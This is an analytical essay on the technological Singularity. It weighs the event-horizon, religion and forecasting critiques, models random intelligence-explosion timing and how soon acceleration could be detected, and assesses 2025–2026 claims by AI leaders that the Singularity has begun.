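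Vinge would defend only a milder claim, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. Hanson found this hard to object to, and accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". The milder claim is less interesting, though, and by the end of the discussion Hanson complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

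### Whether the horizon moves with the observer

A different objection is that the threshold doesn't exist, because it moves as we approach it. Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, calls the Singularity a travelling mirage in his 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He points out that an exponential curve on an ordinary chart always seems to shoot upwards at its latest point, so someone who drew the chart in 1800 would have concluded that the Singularity was happening then.

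Kurzweil agreed that exponential growth is smooth and that the Singularity is not a discrete event, but replied that the same percentage growth can have much larger effects later. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists were interested. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million along the same curve, with far greater consequences for everyone else.

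Kelly is right about exponential curves, but not all growth is exponential. Suppose forecasters can see ahead only until technology is ten times as advanced as when they make the forecast. The next table shows how many years ahead they can see with steady growth of 1 percent a year, and with hyperbolic growth that starts at the same rate and would become infinite in year 100.

| Year of the forecast | Foresight with exponential growth | Foresight with hyperbolic growth |
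|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230 years | 90 years |
| 50 | 230 years | 45 years |
| 90 | 230 years | 9 years |
| 99 | 230 years | 11 months |

With exponential growth, the horizon stays the same distance ahead, as in Kelly's mirage, but with hyperbolic growth it gets closer. The tenfold limit is arbitrary, but any other fixed multiple would give the same pattern. Real growth would slow before year 100, and people might then be able to see further ahead again.

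Kelly also argues that people inside a great transition can't perceive it. He imagines a caveman telling his companions that they are all talking, and none of them knowing what he means. That may well be true of language, which presumably took many generations to develop, but it isn't true of faster changes. The English textile workers who broke machines in 1811, for example, had noticed that machinery was changing their work.

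*Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, compares what insiders and outsiders would see if a society of software minds in a simulated world sped up. If the minds and their world ran twice as fast, the insiders would notice no change in their own lives, but events outside would seem to slow down. Outsiders would see the society speed up but would soon be unable to follow it. Even its messages would come to look like random noise, because perfectly compressed data has no recognisable pattern.

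Claims about a horizon therefore have to specify an observer. People alive in 2026 could be unable to predict the discoveries of 2060 even if minds in 2059 can predict some of them easily. Vinge accepted that someone who became superhuman might see only a horizon that kept moving ahead. But he preferred the word "singularity", partly because the person might not survive the change in any ordinary sense. Similarly, it seems odd to say that an embryo that becomes a child has merely moved on to better things.

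In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) argues that the Singularity has already happened. He identifies it with the Industrial Revolution, or the long nineteenth century, and says it was over by the end of 1918. He calls this a "semi-crank pet notion", but he makes a good case for it. Technology grew exponentially, and so unpredictably that even geniuses could not extrapolate it far ahead. The change disoriented people and transformed their society, their minds and the natural world. In the longer passage quoted by The New Atlantis, Shalizi adds that it created vast, inhuman systems for processing information and controlling people, among them the self-regulating market. The economic historian DeLong, who reprinted the post, divides the same upheaval into a stage from 1750 to 1870 that created the possibilities and a stage from 1870 to 2010 that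 set the pattern of modern life.

If Shalizi is right, people have already lived through a change that their ancestors could not have foreseen. But the nineteenth century was still comprehensible. Children of farmers learned to operate telegraphs, and a patient teacher could have explained a railway timetable to someone from 1750. Vinge's strongly superhuman minds would be different if nobody could explain their reasons to us even afterwards. Shalizi's example is therefore strong evidence that change can be unpredictable without superhuman minds, but weak evidence about what such minds would be like.

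### The charge that it is a religion

Critics have long called the Singularity a religion expressed in technical terms. In 1998 the novelist David Brin placed it in a tradition of "techno-transcendentalism", in which people hope to reach a higher state through knowledge and skill. His earlier examples included Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, nuclear power and space colonies. He noticed that such hopes often came with contempt for existing society. Kelly compares the wish to become immortal by living until the Singularity to the Rapture, when some Christians expect believers to enter heaven without dying. In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan called the Singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision".

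Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed the comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), finding that popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil share the main features of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. Writers of both kinds feel alienated from the present world and expect a transcendent new one, where they will live in new bodies. Some enthusiasts invited the comparison. In the 1998 exchange, Yudkowsky, then a teenager, wrote that "my first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". He later gave up this view and became one of the best-known people warning about the dangers of superintelligence.

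The resemblance to prophecy doesn't mean the Singularity won't happen. Before 1945, a bomb that could destroy a city in an instant sounded like prophecy too. Brin himself thought some kind of singularity was highly likely, largely because he expected weapons of mass destruction to spread until people either became much wiser or destroyed themselves.

If the Singularity is so attractive an idea that people would believe it whether or not it was true, their confidence is hardly evidence for it. Vinge suspected that he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would satisfy some inner need. He also noticed that Yudkowsky presented the Singularity as both good and inevitable, a combination that has helped many ideologies spread, whether or not they were true. He added that the combination is sometimes correct.

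The charge is most damaging to the strong claim that life after the Singularity is unknowable. Sandberg complained that many discussions stopped as soon as someone said that nobody could predict anything about that world, much as believers end an argument by appealing to the will of God. If nothing can be known about it, no evidence can count against the hope that it will be a paradise or the fear that it will be a catastrophe, whereas evidence can show that an estimate of the returns to AI research is wrong.

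### The weaker claim

Yudkowsky's three schools of thought about the Singularity each have a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates future change | Progress follows smooth curves that let us date new inventions fairly precisely |
| Event horizon | Minds greater than ours will make the future different in kind | That future is absolutely unpredictable |
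| Intelligence explosion | Minds that can improve minds create a feedback loop | The loop quickly produces superintelligence |

Yudkowsky observes that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. The first school's extrapolations conflict with both the third school's strong claim and Vinge's wall. Someone who extends Moore's law to 2099 assumes that progress will continue at its present pace, whereas the third school expects it to speed up enormously once minds run on transistors. Yudkowsky complains about people who blend the schools into "Singularity paste", and about critics who know only that some enthusiasts expect something huge to happen.

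The event-horizon school's core claim survives the objections, roughly in the form Vinge settled for. People cannot foresee the particular discoveries and actions of a mind much greater than their own, and forecasts based on past trends would fail sooner as change accelerated. People can still know some physical limits, the likely results of aims they understand, and what would follow if certain conditions held. They know least about what they would most like to know, including what social and political institutions would look like. Nielsen was unsure whether anyone could say much about those institutions, since people are bad at forecasting the institutions of their own society.

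People can still prepare for dangers they can only partly describe. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists challenges that would need attention in advance, including the rights of digital beings, the ownership of resources in space, a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence, and destructive technologies that nobody has concretely anticipated. A government could decide now who would have the authority to inspect and restrict a new kind of weapon, even without knowing what the weapon will be.

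## Whether the threshold can be dated or detected

Forecasters have been naming years for the Singularity since the 1960s. But Sanders (2026) points out in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that nobody has agreed on a measurable threshold. Forecasters have therefore dated different events. Most have dated the arrival of a capable machine, which might come long before society changes abruptly, or without any abrupt change.

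### Six decades of dates

In 1965 Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. By 1993 the writer Charles Platt was complaining that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge responded with specific dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

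Even among people who expect both, a forecast of human-level AI is different from a forecast of the Singularity. Kurzweil's 2005 book predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. He repeated both dates in 2024. In 1998, Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2040 and minds far beyond it by 2050.

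Many AI researchers have doubted the argument for an intelligence explosion. In a survey published in 2017, Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers whether it was broadly correct. Half thought this unlikely or quite unlikely, 21 percent put the chances at about even, and 29 percent thought it likely or quite likely. They answered before modern language models existed, so their views may have changed a good deal.

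Most current forecasts concern the first event. In a later survey by Grace and colleagues, from 2023, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. In November his co-founder Shane Legg gave a 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg. Legg's standard is lower, roughly the cognitive abilities of a typical person.

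*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI overtaking the best programmers in 2027 and superintelligence arriving around the end of that year. In December 2025 a new version of their model predicted the full automation of coding about three years later than before. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his own estimate earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Two changes of that size within a year suggest how uncertain such dates are.

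| Forecast | Date | Event | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | By 2000, more likely than not | A machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Too early to judge |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 2029 | Human-level AI | Too early to judge |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 2045 | The Singularity | Too early to judge |
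| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | 50% chance by 2047 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | Too early to judge |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Around the end of 2027 | Superintelligence | Too early to judge |
| Hassabis, 2026 | 2028 or 2029 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Too early to judge |
| Legg, 2026 | 65% chance before 2028 | "Minimal AGI" | Too early to judge |

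Only Kurzweil's 2045 is a date for the Singularity itself. Vinge's window is for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, though he expected the Singularity to follow very soon after. That window closes in 2030, four years from now, and people may still disagree then about whether he was right. AI systems already prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, but they fail at some things most people find easy, so greater-than-human intelligence may never arrive on one particular day.

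The forecasting platform Metaculus fixes its tests for general AI in advance so that forecasters can agree on whether a system has passed. Its best-known question on the subject requires a single system to pass several tests, including assembling a complicated model car. However, a system could pass them all without changing society.

The economist Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always said to be 20 years away. The comparison is a little unfair to Kurzweil, who has kept the same date for the Singularity for two decades. That date was 40 years away when he published it and is now 19 years away. The comparison also fits the newest forecasts badly, since the dates given by Hassabis and Legg are only one to three years away.

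### If improvements arrive at random

A forecaster might know exactly how AI research accelerates itself and still be unable to predict when the threshold will come. Li and colleagues start from the growth equation with p = 1.39, in which capability reaches infinity after 16.65 months, and replace its smooth growth with separate improvements that arrive at random times. Each improvement multiplies capability by the same factor and shortens the average wait for the next one. If every improvement doubles capability, each average wait is 76 percent as long as the one before.

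The explosion date, when capability in the model becomes infinite, is the sum of all the waits. Randomness does not affect whether this happens, which still depends on whether r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. But it does create a range of possible dates, and the width of that range depends heavily on the size of the improvements.

| Size of each improvement | Average explosion date | Range containing 90% of cases | Chance within 12 months |
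|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | practically none |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

Progress is easier to predict when it comes from hundreds of small improvements, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out, than when it depends on a few large ones, because a single slow start can delay everything. AI research has had both small improvements and large ones, such as the transformer, and nobody knows which kind will matter more in future.

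In this model, the range of likely explosion dates shrinks as the explosion approaches, but not relative to the time remaining. After each improvement, the rest of the process is a copy of the whole, running faster by a fixed factor, so the time remaining always has the same distribution when measured in units of the current average wait for the next improvement. When each improvement is a doubling, the time remaining is between 2.1 and 7.1 of those waits in 90 percent of cases, so the late end of the range is always more than three times the early end. That range is 10 to 32 months if the next doubling is expected to take 4.5 months, and two to seven months if it is expected to take one month.

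If a safeguard takes a year to build and must have a 95 percent chance of being ready in time, work on it has to start while the next doubling is still expected to take at least 5.6 months. Chan and colleagues use a recent estimate of 4.5 months for software efficiency, so if the process in the model began today, it would already be too late. However, the model assumes that AI does all the research, which is not yet true, and Li and colleagues stress that their numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

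The value of r, treated as known so far, is uncertain. One of the main estimates has a 90 percent interval from 0.73 to 2.09. Li and colleagues turn this interval into a probability distribution, which gives a 74 percent chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15 percent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 percent chance of more than ten. The average wait is infinite because values of r barely above 1 lead to enormous delays. An honest forecaster could give a median date but not an average one, and would also have to mention the 26 percent chance of no explosion.

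### How many improvements an observer would need

If the date can't be known in advance, an observer might at least notice that an explosion is under way. Li and colleagues calculate how soon. Their observer records the wait before each improvement and has to choose between two explanations: either improvements arrive at a steady average rate, or the rate goes up with every improvement. Let ℓ be the amount that each improvement adds to the logarithm of the rate. The number of improvements the observer needs is approximately

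n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

where z depends on the accepted risk of error and is 1.645 for a risk of 5 percent.

For improvements of 10 percent, ℓ is (p − 1) × log(1.1) = 0.39 × 0.0953, or about 0.037. The first factor is then 3.19 and the second about 9.0, so the observer needs about 29 improvements. The formula is exact only for very small ℓ, and a full calculation gives 30.

The first few waits provide almost no evidence, because they are nearly the same under both explanations. Later waits provide more, because the wait after k improvements is shorter by a proportion of about kℓ. The strength of the evidence from n waits is the sum of the squares of these differences, roughly ℓ²n³/3, so it grows with the cube of the number of waits. If ℓ is half as large, the observer needs only 59 percent more improvements for equally strong evidence.

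Thirty improvements of 10 percent raise capability 17-fold. They would take 18.6 months on average at a steady rate but 11.4 months with acceleration, when improvements would be arriving nearly three times as fast by the end as at the start. When the observer reaches a verdict, the explosion is probably four to seven months away.

Smaller improvements would give more warning. If each improvement is 1 percent, the observer needs 130 of them, which takes 6.6 months and leaves about ten months of warning. If each is a doubling, nine are enough, but they take 17.3 months on average and probably leave only one to three months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and almost anyone could notice the acceleration without a statistical test.

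These results rest on assumptions that favor the observer, who knows both the original rate of improvement and how strong the acceleration would be. Someone who had to estimate the original rate from the same data would probably need about 46 improvements of 10 percent instead of 29, though Li and colleagues have not proved this. If the strength of the acceleration were also unknown, no number of improvements fixed in advance would be enough to detect every possible acceleration, because a very weak one looks just like none.

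In the model, acceleration begins with the first observation, and the observer decides only once. In reality, it might begin at an unknown date, after years of ordinary progress. An analyst who repeated the test after every new AI model would also have many chances to raise a false alarm.

The hardest condition to meet is that the observer sees every improvement when it happens. Companies keep many of their methods secret, and it is often unclear what counts as one improvement. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. The remaining 719 could be counted as 719 discoveries, as 372, or as fewer, and they all became public on the same day regardless of when the model produced them.

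Figures on how much companies use AI do not measure r. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every day worked by a human researcher. Li and colleagues point out that this figure measures activity, not the amount of effective research, and that some of the increase could come from extra computing power.

### Scores that go to infinity

A curve that shoots upwards can still be misleading. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake on 10 percent of its tasks, and that rate falls by 2 percentage points every year.

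| Year | Error rate | Tasks per mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 |
| 1 | 8% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 6% | 16.7 |
| 3 | 4% | 25 |
| 4 | 2% | 50 |
| 5 | 0% | no finite value |

The middle column and the last column describe the same system, but the middle one is a straight line and the last is a hyperbola with a mathematical singularity in year 5. The only change in year 5 is that the system stops making mistakes on one kind of task.

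Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 mathematical description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from his choice of coordinates, unlike the singularity at the centre, which no change of coordinates can remove.

The same problem affects METR's time horizon, one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress. It is the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50 percent. It has grown exponentially or perhaps faster. But an infinite time horizon would mean only that a model was perfectly reliable at the kind of computer work in the test. The model might still be unable to learn from experience or have original ideas. The test's tasks are also at most 16 hours long, and METR warns against using them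 to estimate longer horizons.

Ord also shows that whether growth accelerates depends on the scale used to measure it. A score can grow faster than exponentially while its logarithm does not, just as chess programs improve exponentially in their odds of winning but linearly in their ratings. Whether growth reaches infinity depends less on the scale, since a quantity that grows without limit has a logarithm that does too. Analysts can measure acceleration on a given scale, but they cannot observe whether growth reaches infinity, because that depends on what happens at levels of capability that no system has reached.

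A finite record of growth may not show whether growth will reach infinity at a finite date. For example, the percentage growth rate of a quantity A could be proportional to A^0.1 or to log A. As A rises from 10,000 to 100,000, the first rate increases by 26 percent and the second by 25 percent, and no benchmark is precise enough to distinguish them. Yet A reaches infinity at a finite date under the first equation and never does under the second.

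A record of accelerating returns is still some evidence for an explosion, and Ord treats it as such. He recommends also checking whether the returns are rising or falling, and how much further developers can shorten the time between generations.

### Announcements that it has already begun

Some leaders of AI companies say that the threshold has already been crossed. In *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive Altman (2025) wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Fortune (2025) took the event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). On another podcast, released on December 6, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity".

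The first and last of these statements are compatible, because someone who falls into a black hole crosses the event horizon before reaching the singularity. But being in the Singularity in July is incompatible with being on its eve in December. Altman was probably speaking loosely, in which case his remarks are poor evidence of when any threshold was crossed.

A deeper problem with his essay is that it describes progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, with the Singularity happening "bit by bit". Kelly used almost the same description to argue that there is no threshold. On a smooth exponential curve, nobody can show that 2025 was past the event horizon and 2020 was not. The essay's prediction that the 2030s will be much like today in the most important ways and wildly different in other important ways would also fit almost any decade.

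Altman made some testable predictions. He thought that systems that can find novel insights would likely arrive in 2026, and that robots that can do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. The first prediction came true. In September, for example, an OpenAI system proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This is evidence of his good judgement about AI, but people who expect no Singularity could have made the same prediction.

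Hassabis closed Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying that we are "at the foothills of the singularity". He told Semafor that he takes the word to mean "the era that we're in", a definition that no observation could contradict. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) quotes a more specific version, in which he expects people to realise in ten years that this period was the foothills.

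An event can reasonably be dated afterwards. The committee that dates American recessions announced in December 2008 that one had begun a year earlier. But its members had agreed to look at employment, income and production, and nobody has agreed on an equivalent list for the Singularity. Without one, people in 2036 could still be arguing about whether the threshold had been crossed by 2026.

*Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by November Silicon Valley's leaders believed AI was driving change faster than people could keep up. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, had even named a day, January 1, 2026.

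Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes the most careful case that the Singularity "has now begun". In a lecture at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok on October 17, published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he defines it as AI drastically speeding up scientific and technical progress as a whole, until people find it hard to keep up. He says that 2026 has brought convincing evidence of this, and he cites several developments. Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. AI has supplied core insights for long-standing mathematical problems, researchers have used it to design viruses from scratch, and it increasingly operates laboratory equipment on its own. Clark gives most weight to the fact that these advances all come from the same underlying technology, so one better model could speed up many fields at once.

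His examples show that AI now contributes to science at the highest level, but not that science as a whole has become faster, which his definition requires. Sanders mentions a lung disease drug designed with generative AI. Its developer gave it to the first patient in a new trial in September. AI may have found the drug quickly, but researchers still have to follow 320 patients for 52 weeks.

Clark does make a testable claim. He observes that research productivity has been falling in most countries for half a century, but he expects the pace of science to rise in the coming years. If new drugs, materials and energy technologies still take as long to develop in the early 2030s as they do now, he will have been wrong about 2026.

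Altman's latest remarks make his claim harder to test. He expects AI to make society much richer, but adds that "GDP may go down" because so many things will become cheap. That is possible, but anyone who says the Singularity has begun, and that it need not show in output or the shape of the curve, should say what other evidence would show it.

### Readings that would count against it

In 1993, Vinge listed signs that would show whether the Singularity was approaching. If it was, he expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs, truly productive work to be limited to a shrinking elite, and radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster. If it was not, he expected improvements in computer hardware to begin levelling off in the early 2000s. The hardware evidence was ambiguous. Processor clock speeds stopped rising in about 2005, but the number of transistors on a chip kept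 doubling for roughly another decade. He gave no numbers for the positive signs, so they were too vague to be proved wrong.

Four measurements would be more useful, provided that people agreed beforehand how to read them.

| Indicator | Reading in favour | Reading against |
|---|---|---|
| Generation time | Each generation of AI takes less time to build than the last and improves at least as much | Neither the time per generation nor the gain per generation improves |
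| Share of AI research that AI does | Progress speeds up as the share rises, even allowing for extra staff and chips | The share approaches 100 percent and the pace hardly changes |
| Software efficiency | Each doubling takes less time than the one before | Doublings take as long as before, or longer, once AI does nearly all the research |
| Spread beyond AI research | Other sciences, construction and manufacturing leave their old trends | AI accelerates for many years while they stay on trend |

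Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. Since growth can accelerate even at a fixed generation time, the companies would also have to report the gain per generation. If every model took six months to build and doubled capability, capability would grow fourfold a year, but the growth rate would not rise.

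The automated share is the easiest of the four to misread. Anthropic's figure of 26 percent in August 2026 depends on how the company divides research into tasks, and it could rise simply because AI created more easy tasks.

The theory makes a testable prediction about software efficiency. If r is 1.39 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the fifth should begin about a year after full automation and take about a month and a half. If it took 4.5 months or more, that would be evidence against the central estimate of r. In Li and colleagues' model, a delay that long would have only about a 5 percent chance of occurring if the estimate were right, even if each doubling came from a single discovery, and a lower chance if each came from many small improvements.

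All three could point to an intelligence explosion while life outside the AI companies went on much as before. Only the fourth bears directly on the Singularity, and it is the only one outsiders can check without the companies' help. Davidson's threshold of 30 percent annual growth and Nordhaus's of 20 percent are clear enough to test. If falling prices made output a bad guide, as Altman expects, physical quantities could replace it, such as electricity generated, buildings completed and the time from a drug's discovery to its approval.

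The fourth test also needs a deadline, because believers can always say that the effects are still coming. A reasonable deadline would be ten years after AI begins doing nearly all AI research, which is long enough to build power stations and run several rounds of clinical trials. If those quantities were still within their historical range by then, AI would have failed to produce a Singularity on any timescale its current advocates have in mind.
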